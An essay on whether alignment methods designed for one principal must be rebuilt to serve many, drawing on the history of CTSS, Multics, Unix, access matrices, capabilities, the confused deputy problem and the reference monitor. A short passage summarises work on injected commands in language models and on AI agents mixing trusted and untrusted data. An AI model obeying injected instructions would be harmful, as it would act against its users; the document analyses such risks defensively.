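# Would alignment methods built for one principal have to be rebuilt for many? Precedents from multi-user and distributed computing

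## What is the claim, and what would count as a redesign?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people want them to. Researchers developed much of it with one person in mind, or by merging many people's judgments into one score, but AI systems now serve teams, companies and whole populations whose members want different things. Computing went through a change that looks similar. Early computers ran one person's program at a time. From the 1960s engineers made them serve many people at once, and later spread single programs over many machines, replacing much of what they had built before. Whether alignment methods must also be rebuilt depends on how similar the two cases are and on what counts as rebuilding.

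### The CTSS password incident

An accident at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s illustrates this kind of assumption on a small scale. MIT ran the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), which let about thirty people at separate terminals share one large IBM computer. Corbató, who led its development, described the accident in his 1991 Turing Award lecture, *On Building Systems That Will Fail*. One afternoon, everyone who logged in saw the complete file of users' passwords instead of the usual message of the day. This went on for 15 or 20 minutes, until a user telephoned the administrator. The staff shut the system down and spent the next twelve hours changing every password.

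CTSS gave each user a directory, a separate collection of files, and allowed only one person at a time to work in it. The system's own files, including the passwords and the message of the day, were in a directory of the same kind. About a dozen programmers came to maintain those files while the machine ran almost continuously, and the one-person rule slowed them down, so they persuaded Corbató to lift it for the system directory. Everyone overlooked that the text editor kept its working copy of a file in the same directory, always under the same name. This was harmless as long as only one person at a time worked in each directory.

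The accident could have begun when a programmer opened the message of the day and a colleague then opened the password file. The editor gave both working copies the same name, so the colleague's copy would have overwritten the programmer's. When the programmer saved, the passwords would have gone into the message.

Others from that time tell the story slightly differently. McIlroy (2018), in *Origin of the MOTD file?*, a message to a Unix history mailing list, agrees about the shared administrator account and the fixed file name, but remembers an alert user halting the machine with a one-line program, whereas Corbató describes a telephone call. Neither gives a date, but Walden and Van Vleck (2011), in *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)*, place the incident at 5 PM on a Friday in 1966. Van Vleck, who had to change the passwords, names the user as Bill Mathews and gives a different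 halting instruction. McIlroy's version uses an address that refers to itself endlessly, which, going by Van Vleck's description of the hardware, would not have frozen that machine.

Morris (1979), in a paper with Ken Thompson on password security, dates the accident to the early 1960s. That is hard to reconcile with McIlroy's remark that people at Bell Labs, where Morris worked, began using CTSS in 1965, so 1966 is the most likely date. Saltzer (1975), in *Case Studies of Protection System Failures*, the earliest of these accounts, says the editor appended the passwords to the end of the message rather than swapping the two. These discrepancies don't affect the explanation of the cause, which was a collision over the editor's temporary file.

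The editor worked perfectly with one person per directory, so no test with one person would have found a fault in it. Its safety depended on a rule in another part of the system, and when Corbató relaxed that rule he had no list of the programs that relied on it. CTSS was designed for many users, with special hardware to keep one person's program out of another's memory, but its editor still contained a single-user assumption (a design's reliance, often unstated, on only one person using it at a time).

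The two programmers didn't disagree, either. Each wanted to make an ordinary edit, and both edits could have gone through. Keeping people's work separate is a different problem from deciding between people who want opposite things, and much of the comparison with alignment depends on that difference.

### Users, principals and alignment

An operating system is the program that manages other programs' access to the hardware. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture for networks of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions. The paper describes the key contribution of operating systems as mediation, meaning that programs do not handle the hardware directly and one program cannot freely take or alter what another is using. A user is a person who works with the system, normally through an account. A node is one of several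 computers that communicate over a network.

"Principal" has two meanings, and it is easy to switch between them in this argument without noticing. In security, a principal is the person or body on whose authority a program acts. In economics, it is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts, as a manager acts for a company's owners. Writers on alignment mostly use the economic sense; LaCroix (2026), for instance, analyses value alignment as a principal–agent problem. The CTSS administrators were several users but arguably one principal in either sense, because they shared an account and worked for the same computing service.

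A common definition of alignment comes from Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, where an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition has only one H, but H need not be one human being. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also counts an institution as a single stakeholder if its members are organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person, but does not specify when an institution meets that condition.

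The most widely used alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict their choices by giving each answer a numerical reward. The developers then train the original model to earn high rewards. Many people supply the comparisons, but each answer usually gets only one number. A method therefore counts as single-principal if its definitions, data or objective refer to one person or to one merged set of wishes.

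### The argument, and who has made it

Put in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Early software assumed one user at a time and one machine. When engineers dropped those assumptions, they had to redesign much of what rested on them.
2. Alignment methods assume one principal.
3. AI systems will have to serve many principals.
4. The assumption of one principal does the same work in alignment methods as the assumption of one user, or one machine, did in early software.
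5. So alignment methods will need a redesign too.

People who find the comparison natural tend to leave out the fourth step, which needs the most support. An assumption can be everywhere in a field and still be easy to drop if the methods never depended on it much. The history in the first step also needs care, because engineers carried many old programs over into the new systems, and a precedent in which most things survived would support a much weaker conclusion. Even if we grant every step, a few episodes from another field give a reason to expect a redesign but cannot show that one is unavoidable.

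No one appears to have published the whole argument. Different authors have made parts of it, and several of them draw milder conclusions from those parts.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, come closest to concluding that the methods must be rebuilt. They note that the usual training format puts every instruction under one "user" role and that RLHF typically reduces preferences to one reward. They argue that an agent with several principals has to weigh separate and possibly conflicting interests, which means "rethinking both training objectives and evaluation protocols". They base this on economics and the form of the training data, and don't draw on the history of computing. Rethinking an objective also may or may not mean replacing the method that uses it.

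The computing comparison appears in work on security. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 proposal for training language models to rank the instructions they receive, likens a language model to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, the unrestricted mode that real operating systems reserve for themselves. It also cites a 1965 paper by Corbató and Victor Vyssotsky on the successor to CTSS. But it draws only a modest remedy from this history, which is to train the model to defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict. That remedy is aimed at untrusted outsiders who slip in commands, which is a different problem from two legitimate users who disagree.

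In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) match the parts of an agent to the parts of an operating system. The software that runs the agent corresponds to the kernel, and the language model to an untrusted user. They tested four widely used open-source agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context, the text the model works from, much as if an operating system let every program write to the same memory.

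Pirch and colleagues found that well-established operating-system techniques would mitigate many of the faults, though they regard some of what these agents can do as insecure by design, which sounds like a case for starting again. One group of projects they describe runs the existing agent unchanged inside a restricted environment, because adding security to a finished agent is difficult and error-prone. All this concerns protection from attack. The mapping treats the language model as the user, so it leaves out the human users and their competing wishes.

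*ARCHES* gives the fullest reasoning on whether AI systems will have many principals. Once anyone can delegate effectively to a powerful AI system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its makers may disagree about its use, and both its makers and their rivals will have reasons to produce copies. Safety research that considers only one human and one system can therefore mislead. The implications for technical work are less clear. *ARCHES* describes an optimistic view, on which people could coordinate their separately aligned systems by non-technical means. Its precedent from computer science is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which governs protocols such as TCP/IP (the rules by which computers exchange data on the internet) without a formal hierarchy. On the pessimistic view, people would struggle to coordinate without technical preparation, and the example is the stock-market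 "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from the trading algorithms of competing firms. So people have already used computing history to argue that technical solutions for many principals can wait.

### Patch, added layer and redesign

"Rebuilding" can mean anything from changing a file name to building a new machine, so the claim can't be tested until the word is defined more narrowly. A patch is a local change that keeps the system's structure and its promises, meaning anything it lets users rely on. An added layer is a new component under or around an old system that lets the old system keep the assumption it was built on. A redesign requires new basic components or withdraws a promise the old system made. The questions below tell these three apart in most cases.

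| Question | Patch | Added layer | Redesign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do old programs still run? | Yes | Yes, unchanged, on top of the new component or inside it | Often not, or only after changes |
| Does the change need a component that no old part could supply? | No | Often, but outside the old system | Usually, within the system itself |
| Has anyone withdrawn an old promise, or proved that no system can keep it? | No | No | Sometimes, and that is enough by itself |

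Whether a change counts as a redesign depends on which part of the system is being considered, so anyone who calls a change a redesign has to say what was redesigned. CTSS needed changes to the processor, which made it a redesign of the machine. But most programs written for the old way of working still ran on it, so for those programs it was a layer.

A proof of impossibility would be the strongest evidence, since no amount of engineering can overcome it. Alignment has at least one candidate: Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that no RLHF system can at once closely represent diverse human values, stay within feasible amounts of data and computation, and resist manipulation and changed conditions, and that patches keep running into this same limit. If they are right, the limit is serious, but it would not count as the loss of a promise, because RLHF never came with a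 guarantee of representing everyone. Its promise was closer to "answers that the raters tend to prefer", which the result does not rule out.

The CTSS editor is an easier case. A programmer could have made the editor include the user's terminal number in each temporary file name, so that no two sessions shared a file. This would have been a small patch, because old programs would have kept running, CTSS could already tell its terminals apart, and no one would have lost anything they had been promised. Alternatively, a queue could have admitted one person at a time to the system directory. That would have added a layer without changing the editor, and the editor's assumption would have held again, but the programmers would have gone back to the waiting they had complained about.

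Van Vleck also credits the accident with the idea of storing passwords in a scrambled form that nobody can turn back into the original. An administrator could then no longer read a password off the file. But according to Saltzer, the administrator had no interest in the passwords and kept a printed copy of the list only to avoid giving two people the same user name. Because no one relied on being able to read the passwords, that ability was not much of a promise, and losing it hardly counts as a redesign.

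The unique file name does not solve the problem of the shared account. Two administrators can still open the password file at the same moment, and whoever saves last overwrites the other's changes. Because a dozen people share one identity, the system cannot let one of them edit the message of the day without also giving that person access to the passwords, and it cannot record who changed what. Fixing that requires separate identities and rules for what each may do to a shared file, and every program that touches those files then has to follow the rules. Saltzer told students to ask of each failure, among other questions, whether it belonged to a more general class that the same system probably exhibited in other forms. This one plainly could, since any other program that wrote to a fixed file name in the current directory had the same fault, which could appear once a second person logged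 in.

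## What had to change for one computer to serve many people at once?

### Batch processing

Around 1960, most people who used a large computer never touched it. At MIT, a programmer handed in a deck of punched cards, and operators copied many people's decks onto one magnetic tape. A controlling program, the FORTRAN Monitor System, read one job at a time from the tape, ran it and wrote the results to a second tape for printing. This was called batch processing. According to Walden and Van Vleck, each job had the entire machine while it ran, including every channel to the tape drives and all 32,768 words of memory, each of which was 36 bits long and held one number or instruction. A small routine loaded with each job stopped the job if it ran past its time estimate.

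A program could store data at any address, start any tape drive or halt the processor. A faulty program usually spoiled only its own run, and the next job started afresh. Programmers had no reason to write down that they were assuming a single user, because the operators ran one job at a time.

McCarthy (1959), in *Memorandum to P. M. Morse Proposing Time-Sharing*, asked the head of MIT's Computation Center for "a complete revision in the way the machine is used". Programmers were waiting between 3 and 36 hours for the results of a run. An average debugging run took three minutes, and McCarthy calculated that this was long enough to execute every instruction of a 500-instruction program 14,000 times. A programmer tracing the fault step by step would need to execute each instruction about ten times at most. Because the next attempt might be a day away, programmers had the computer print the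 contents of perhaps a thousand memory locations to look at twenty. McCarthy wanted the computer to serve other people while one person read and thought, so that each could get an answer in about a second.

Some machines already ran several programs at once, but their programmers had written those programs as a set, debugged them and given each a fixed area of memory. McCarthy said MIT would instead have "a continuously changing population of programs, most of which are erroneous". He listed the equipment he thought it needed: terminals, an exchange to connect them, and an interrupt, which makes the processor switch from its current program to another task. An alarm clock would get the machine out of endless loops.

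He suggested a circuit that would catch any address outside a program's own range, so that a faulty program couldn't destroy others, but he wasn't sure the change was feasible. He thought software would do well enough without it. For example, a compiler, which translates a programmer's text into machine instructions, could produce only programs that stayed inside their own areas of memory. He thought people worried too much about this, since the risk need be no greater than that of an operator's mistake.

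### The changes to the IBM machine

The builders of CTSS changed the hardware. *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* (Corbató, Daggett and Daley, 1962) lists the hardware problems that time-sharing raised, and most of them correspond to something a batch program had been free to do.

| What a batch program could do | What goes wrong with several users | Remedy on the 1962 list |
| --- | --- | --- |
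| Keep the processor until it finished | One endless loop stops everybody | A clock that interrupts after a short burst |
| Use any memory address | A stray write damages someone else's program | Memory protection |
| Stay where the monitor loaded it | The system has to move it to make room | Relocation of every address as the program runs |
| Start any input or output device | A tape can deliver its data into another user's program | Traps on all input and output instructions |
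| Keep its data on its own cards and tapes | People at terminals need their files at any moment | A large disk for everyone's files |

They also wanted a memory of about a million words, far more than any of their machines had, so that all the active programs could stay in it at once.

The supervisor, a program that stays in memory and controls all the others, depends on interrupts from a clock. The clock in CTSS counted sixtieths of a second. *The Compatible Time-Sharing System* (Corbató, Daggett and colleagues, 1963) gives the supervisor's basic unit of time, or quantum, as about a fifth of a second. At each interrupt, the supervisor could collect what people had typed and decide whose program to run next.

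The processor also needed two modes, so that user programs could not switch off the clock. In the supervisor's mode, every instruction worked. In the users' mode, an instruction that operated a device, changed the mode or altered the memory limits caused a trap, in which the processor refused the instruction and handed control to the supervisor. User programs also used traps to request legitimate services. To read a file, for example, a program executed a forbidden instruction containing the name of the service, and the supervisor recognised the request and read the file.

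### Base-and-bound addressing

Memory protection and relocation fit together in a scheme known as base-and-bound addressing. Suppose the supervisor loads a program 8,000 words long at address 20,000. The programmer wrote it as if it started at address 0, so its valid addresses run from 0 to 7,999. The processor keeps the starting point (the base, 20,000) in one register and the length (the bound, 8,000) in another. For every address *a* that the program uses, the processor applies one rule:

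- if 0 ≤ *a* < bound, go to location base + *a*;
- otherwise, trap to the supervisor.

When the program refers to address 500, it reaches location 20,500. If a fault makes it refer to address 9,000, the check fails and the supervisor takes over. Without the check, the program would reach location 29,000, which might hold another user's data.

To move the program to 12,000, the supervisor copies the 8,000 words and changes the base. Address 500 then refers to location 12,500, and nothing in the program has to change. Adjusting the addresses only once, when the program is loaded, wouldn't be enough, because an interrupted program may have left a number in a processor register. The supervisor has no way to determine whether that number is an address, which needs adjusting after a move, or part of a calculation, which doesn't.

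The real CTSS hardware was coarser than this example. It treated memory as 128 blocks of 256 words. Two registers marked the ends of the permitted range, and a third held the number of blocks to add to each address. A base therefore had to be a multiple of 256, and the closest one below 20,000 was 19,968.

### Taking turns

The first version of CTSS kept only one user's program in memory at a time. To change users, the supervisor swapped programs, copying the current one out to tape and the next one in. Swapping was slow, so a busy system that gave everyone equal short turns would have spent most of its time swapping.

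Corbató's scheduling rule gave large programs longer turns, less often. Let *w* be the size of a program in words and *s* the number of words that the machine can swap in one quantum. The program joins a queue at level

ℓ = ⌊log₂(⌊*w*/*s*⌋ + 1)⌋,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down, and its turn lasts 2^ℓ quanta. A program that takes three quanta to swap starts at level 2 and runs for four. If it hasn't finished or answered its user by then, it moves to level 3 and waits for a turn of eight. The supervisor always serves the lowest occupied level first, so short requests get quick answers. Since a turn lasts at least as long as the swap, the machine never spends more than half its time swapping. Even so, Corbató and colleagues estimated that a 7090 with a disk could guarantee service to only four people, with a worst wait of 32 seconds for a trivial reply. Faster drums, they thought,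 could raise the number to about 120.

Users competed for the processor when several of them wanted it at the same moment, but processor time can be divided into pieces small enough for everyone to have some. The rule for sharing it depended only on a program's size and how long it had run, so nobody had to judge whose work mattered more.

### Keeping the old batch jobs

CTSS was "compatible" because the old batch system went on running inside it. In the version that MIT demonstrated on an IBM 709 in November 1961, however, the supervisor took the lowest 5,000 words of memory and left 27,000 for users, so a program written for the whole memory no longer fit. The 1962 paper called for a second bank of memory for the supervisor. MIT got one with its new 7090, which it soon upgraded to the faster 7094. The supervisor now had 32,768 words in bank A and users had another 32,768 in bank B, so a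 batch job could again use the full memory it was written for.

The supervisor treated the FORTRAN Monitor System, with slight changes, as one more user with the lowest priority. Jobs written for that system ran whenever the people at terminals left the processor idle. The hardware did not protect input and output well enough, so the team had to write what the 1963 guide by Corbató and colleagues calls an "intricate" program to check what these jobs did with the tape drives and other devices. Because old jobs could still run, the Computation Center didn't have to move about 400 research users and a similar number of students to time-sharing all at once. Regular service began in the summer of 1963.

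The isolation that kept users from affecting or observing one another was good but had gaps. The 7094 had an instruction that executed whatever instruction was at a given address. If this instruction pointed at itself, the processor looped forever without reaching a point where the clock could interrupt it, and an operator had to reset the machine. Walden and Van Vleck record that a large algebra program did this by accident in about 1965, and everyone using the system when this happened lost their work.

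CTSS changed the machine only slightly, adding a clock, a second mode, three registers and more memory. IBM sold the changes as special orders on a standard product.

### Why sharing was harder than taking turns

The 1962 paper describes the "great care" taken to make each user independent of the others, but adds that it would sometimes be useful if they were not. A management game, for instance, needs several terminals connected to one program. Within two years, sharing between users had become central to the plans. In *System Requirements for Multiple-Access, Time-shared Computers*, Corbató (1964) wrote that time-sharing was possible on most existing computers but that none of them was well designed for it. He had found that the great benefit of CTSS came from the services and programs people could share, and that access to the processor was only a means to that. Walden and Van Vleck likewise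 call shared files the biggest discovery of the CTSS years.

Controlled sharing means letting users use each other's data or programs under rules that the system enforces. CTSS had a form of it. Bensoussan, Clingen and Daley (1972), in *The Multics Virtual Memory*, explain that when a program requested data, the file system checked whether the user was allowed to have it, then put a copy in the program's memory. To change the original, the program had to make another request, which the file system also checked. But once the data was in memory, the hardware had a record only of where the program's whole area began and ended, not of where each part had come from or what the user was allowed to do with it.

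Programs were even harder to share. Suppose thirty people use the same library routine, and the system keeps one copy in memory for all of them. Base-and-bound registers give each user one continuous area, and the routine has to be outside it. Corbató worked through the consequences on the 7094. The routine must run in the supervisor's mode, because in the users' mode it couldn't reach both its own constants and the caller's data. A mistake in it can then harm any user, so it must have no faults. It must also check every address it receives, including the end of every list of numbers, in case a caller's error leads it into another person's area. Because the supervisor may move the caller's program while the routine is running, the routine can reach the caller's data only through tables that the supervisor keeps up to date.

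He concluded that this was possible but "very involved", and called it an object lesson in the dangers of trying to "program around" poor hardware. A second set of base and bound registers for the shared routine would have removed much of the trouble. The general solution was to let a program consist of many separate pieces, some private and some shared, each with its own limits.

### Segments, pages and access bits on the GE 645

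Multics, the successor to CTSS, was built around that idea. MIT, Bell Telephone Laboratories and General Electric began developing it together in 1964. In *Introduction and Overview of the Multics System*, Corbató and Vyssotsky (1965) repeated that time-sharing was possible on many computers, "especially after minor but basic modifications", but said their own objectives required equipment features "not present in any existing computer".

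*System Design of a Computer for Time Sharing Applications*, by Glaser, Couleur and Oliver, describes how the designers modified an existing General Electric machine, the 635, to make the GE 645. The 635 could already work with several processors and had two modes and a relocation register. The 645 had a new input-output controller and a faster drum, but by far the largest change was in how the machine found a word in memory.

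On the 645, each program or body of data formed a segment, a named piece of memory with its own length. An address consisted of a segment number and the position of a word within that segment, each of which could take 2¹⁸ (262,144) values. Each running program had a table with one entry, called a descriptor, for every segment it could use. The descriptor recorded the segment's location and length, and its access bits showed what the user was allowed to do with the segment, such as read, write or execute it.

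Suppose a compiler 8,000 words long is at location 20,000, and is segment 12 in the tables of two users. An ordinary user has permission only to execute it, and the programmer who maintains it may also read and write it. When either of them refers to word 500 of segment 12, the processor

1. checks that the table has an entry 12;
2. fetches that entry, and traps if it marks the segment as missing from memory;
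3. checks that word 500 is within the segment's length;
4. checks that the access bits allow the operation;
5. goes to location 20,500.

Both users can run the same copy of the compiler there. If the ordinary user's program tries to write to the word, step 4 fails and the supervisor takes over, while the maintainer's attempt succeeds. A reference to word 9,000 fails at step 3 for both of them, just as it would under base-and-bound addressing. The 645 added a separate base and bound for each segment, and a different set of rights to the same segment for each user. The compiler no longer needed to run in the supervisor's mode, so a fault in it could do much less harm.

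Pages solved the separate problem of finding room in memory. Segments varied in size and could grow, and moving them to make space would have wasted time. Multics therefore divided each segment into pages of 1,024 words that could be placed anywhere in memory. Word 5,000 of a segment, for example, is word 904 of page 4, counting pages from zero. The processor looked up page 4 in a second table to find its location. If the page was not in memory, a trap invoked the supervisor, which fetched it from the drum or disk, and the program then resumed. Programmers worked with segments and did not have to know about pages.

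Looking up two tables for every memory reference would have been far too slow, so the processor kept the most recently used entries in a small, fast memory of its own. A trap could also now occur halfway through an instruction, whereas most computers could stop only between instructions. Glaser and colleagues added circuits that recorded the processor's exact state so it could resume from the same point.

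Corbató and Vyssotsky called segments "the only reasonable way" to let several people share programs and data at once. This was an engineering judgement. Corbató's own report the year before had shown another way that worked, and no one proved that the old hardware couldn't support such sharing. The case for a redesign was that each shared program would otherwise have needed its own special arrangements, any of which could have let one user damage another.

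### Cost and delay

*Structure of the Multics Supervisor*, by Vyssotsky, Corbató and Graham, said in 1965 that the system would be in operational use in 1966. The modified computers became available only in early 1967, and Multics opened for general use at MIT in October 1969. *Multics*, a review of the project's first seven years by Corbató, Saltzer and Clingen, put the work before that opening at about 150 person-years of design and system programming, and estimated another 50 for improvements since. Corbató and his colleagues warned that even this total understates the effort such a project requires, because anyone starting a similar one has to allow for the chance that it fails.

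The delay came partly from an unplanned phase of rebuilding. When the team put the parts together, many ran much more slowly than expected. For example, the early programs for managing memory handed out storage in pieces of varying size, and the simpler programs that replaced them, which used a fixed size, were more than ten times faster. By 1972 the MIT installation could serve about 55 fairly demanding users, not the "few hundred" the designers had forecast. It was also crashing once or twice a day, though two other sites, where nobody was changing the system as it ran, had almost no crashes from software.

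Not all of this was due to controlled sharing. The project had nine goals, among them continuous service and room for growth, and the team wrote most of the system in a new programming language whose first compiler produced slow programs. Multics also contained about ten times as much code as CTSS, which had itself taken from 1960 to 1963 to develop. The redesign relied heavily on the modified machine before it. The programmers wrote Multics on CTSS, and Corbató and colleagues considered that help "of pivotal importance" in finishing when they did.

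This time the designers paid less attention to old programs. They let General Electric's existing batch system run on the 645 alongside Multics, but made no particular attempt to make the two compatible. Later one programmer spent eight months learning both systems and writing an environment that ran programs for the old machine under Multics, many of them unmodified. So even here a layer kept much of the older software usable, although it was added after the redesign and wasn't part of the plan.

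### Unix and the simpler alternative

Bell Labs left the Multics project in 1969. That year Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, who had worked on Multics there, began what became Unix, a much smaller system for a small computer. They kept much from the earlier systems. Walden and Van Vleck trace the Unix shell script, a file of commands that runs as a program, to a CTSS facility called RUNCOM, and the Unix text formatter to another CTSS program.

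Unix dropped the segments of Multics and shared data more as CTSS had. When a program opened a file, the system checked the user's permission, and the program then read copies of the data into its own memory. Two people's programs could use the same file, but one program's changes reached the other only after the first had written them back and the second had read the file again. Many users found this acceptable, and it allowed the system to be far simpler and to run on much cheaper machines.

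Unix narrows the conclusion that can be drawn from Multics. Isolation required only a modified processor, and most old programs still worked. Sharing through files could be added as a layer, because each program could go on treating its memory as private while the file system handled the other users. The redesign was needed to share programs and data directly in memory, with a check on every reference. Processor makers later built pages and access bits into ordinary computers, and Unix systems then began to let several programs work on one file in memory at the same time.

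## What had to be invented to control what each user may do?

The access bits on the GE 645 let the processor refuse a forbidden write, but someone still had to decide which bits to set for each user. On a batch machine this question never arose, and a file needed a name and a location but no owner. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, observed that a system can be complete without any protection if its users are "friendly and infallible". Real users make mistakes, their programs have bugs, and some people want to read data that isn't theirs.

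### Why a request is not enough

Suppose a program sends the system a request to delete file 45. The request is the same whether it comes from the file's owner or from a stranger. Adding the sender's name doesn't help, because a program can put any name in a request.

Lampson's solution was for the system to supply the sender's name. In his example, a program that the system identifies as 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45, 9, and the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. The system adds the first number from its own records, and the sender can't change it. The number doesn't have to be kept secret like a password. One user can shout it across the room to another, because knowing it doesn't let anyone else send messages under it.

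The system also needs a record of who owns each file and what everyone else may do with it. Older programs' requests did not contain this information, because the programs were written when anyone could do anything to any file. The programs did not need to change, though, because once a person has logged in, the system can attach that person's identity to every request their programs make. CTSS did this, and Lampson counts its lists of permitted users among the first protection systems.

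### The access matrix

Lampson described permissions as a table, the access matrix. Each row stands for a "domain", meaning any context with its own set of rights, such as a user or a single program, and each column stands for a thing that needs protection. Here is a small matrix with three users and three files.

| | Budget | Letter | Compiler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | owner, read, write | | execute |
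| Ben | read*, write | owner, read, write | execute |
| Chloe | | read | owner, read, write, execute |

When Chloe's program tries to read the budget, the system checks Chloe's row under "Budget", finds no permission there and blocks the attempt. Ben's program can read the budget and change it.

Lampson also gave rules for changing the table. An owner can add any right to the file's column, so Ana can let Chloe read the budget. He called the asterisk a copy flag, and it lets the holder of a right pass that right on. Ben can therefore let Chloe read the budget without asking Ana, but cannot let her write to it. Lampson left open whether an owner should be able to take rights away, though most systems allowed it.

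Ana and Ben both have permission to write to the budget. If Ana wants to spend more on travel and Ben wants to spend less, the matrix permits both changes but has no rule for choosing between them.

### Access lists and capabilities

In a real system most of the table is empty, so designers store only the filled cells, either by column or by row.

Storing the access matrix by column gives each file an access control list. The budget's list would be "Ana: owner, read, write; Ben: read*, write". When a program requests the budget, the system looks up the identity of the user running the program.

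Storing it by row gives each user or program a set of capabilities. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object it names. Ben's programs would hold one ticket for reading and writing the budget, another for the letter and a third for running the compiler. The system checks the ticket and doesn't need to know who is presenting it.

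An access list makes it easy to see who can read a file and to remove someone. With capabilities, which work like tickets, the owner may have to track down every copy to do either. Lampson noted that many systems combined the two methods. When a program opens a file, it asks for the file by name, the system checks the list once, and the program receives a capability for later use.

Both methods record the same table, but an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time-sharing services, showed that they differ in more than convenience.

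### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Tymshare's engineers had made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in a file there called STAT. Ordinary users had no right to write in SYSX, so the engineers gave the compiler a special licence to write to any file in that directory.

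The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, BILL, which was also in SYSX. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the licence. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The obvious remedy is to check the rights of the person running the compiler. The table below shows what happens under that rule and the alternatives.

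| Whose rights the system checks | Statistics to STAT | Debugging output to the user's own file | Debugging output to BILL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's only | Refused (wrong) | Allowed | Refused |
| The compiler's own only | Allowed | Refused (wrong) | Allowed (wrong) |
| Either is enough | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed (wrong) |
| Both must agree | Refused (wrong) | Refused (wrong) | Refused |

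Tymshare's system worked like the third row. Limiting the licence to STAT would have saved the billing records, but a user could still have named STAT as the file for debugging output and wiped out the statistics. The system should let the program write statistics to STAT but not debugging output. A rule about who is running which program can't make that distinction, because the user, program and file are the same in both cases.

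Hardy also considered having the compiler check the file name. It couldn't reject every name in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to that directory, and the directory didn't yet have that name when the compiler was written. Rejecting only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The compiler's code was correct until the engineers granted the licence, much as the CTSS editor was safe until Corbató relaxed a rule elsewhere.

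Hardy explained that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to specify whose authority to use. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and the user's. This solved the compiler's problem, but some applications needed more than two authorities, and programs also needed authority over things other than files. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown to contain fourteen "ands" and "ors".

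With capabilities, the compiler holds a ticket for STAT from the start. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a ticket for the file that should receive it. The user has no ticket for BILL, so can't hand one over. For each task, the compiler uses the ticket supplied for that task, which both identifies the file and grants permission to write to it.

Hardy concluded that capabilities must be the foundation of a system, and that some systems that added them to older mechanisms got the disadvantages of both. He didn't name those systems, and he was senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS system was built on capabilities. Existing systems could partly fix the problem without being rebuilt. On Unix, a user can have the command interpreter open the output file with the user's own rights and pass the open file to the compiler. Lampson had pointed out that an open file works much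 like a capability. Programs that accept file names and open the files themselves remain vulnerable.

### Can anyone predict where a right will end up?

Before Ana gives Ben the right to read the budget, she might want to know whether Chloe could ever get that right too. Looking at Chloe's row isn't enough. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that someone has to check whether a user has access now, whether that user can change who has access, whether that user can change who may make that change, and so on.

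Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman turned this into a mathematical question in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). Their model consists of an access matrix and a fixed set of commands. Each command may first test whether certain rights are in certain cells, then carries out a series of basic operations, each of which adds or removes a right, or creates or destroys a row or column. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that didn't contain it before. Since an owner can always give a right away, checking for leaks is useful only if it leaves out the people who are trusted not to do so.

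They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind and every starting matrix, whether a given right can leak. The proof uses an access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

1. Each square of the tape becomes a user in the matrix, and an "own" right links each square to the next.
2. A right that the user holds over itself stands for the symbol on that square. Another such right marks where the machine is reading and what state it is in.
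3. Each possible move of the machine becomes a command that changes these rights. If the machine reaches the end of its tape so far, the command creates a new user.
4. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state.

An algorithm that could always predict the leak could therefore predict whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, and mathematicians had already proved that no algorithm can do that.

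However, a program can check for leaks if each command performs only one basic operation. The shortest sequence of commands that causes a leak then has a maximum length, so the program can check every sequence up to that length. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the analysis of how hard this case is and corrected the proof. The one-operation restriction is severe because it rules out even a command that creates a file and records its owner, which takes two operations.

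More useful restrictions soon followed. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, records that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system for which the question can be decided in time proportional to the system's size. Minsky and Sandhu then explored the boundary between decidable and undecidable cases.

Designers could also stop users from passing on certain rights. Under mandatory access control, administrators label files and people with levels such as Secret and Top Secret, and a file's owner cannot override the labels. Someone without Top Secret clearance cannot read a Top Secret file, whatever Ana and Ben do with the rights they control. Military systems had begun to use such labels before anyone proved the theorem.

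Harrison and colleagues thought the result shouldn't discourage people trying to verify operating systems, who would have to work on restricted or individual cases. It gave designers a reason to choose simpler rules, but it ruled out no guarantee that people relied on, because no designer had promised an operating system that could predict every leak under any rules its users might invent.

### The reference monitor

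A correct table of permissions is useless if programs can get around it. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, and it asked a panel of specialists how to make that safe. Glaser, one of the designers of the GE 645, chaired the panel. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported its answer, which was a reference monitor. This is a mechanism that checks every attempt by any program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what is authorised. It has to meet three requirements:

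- no program can tamper with it;
- it checks every reference, without exception;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

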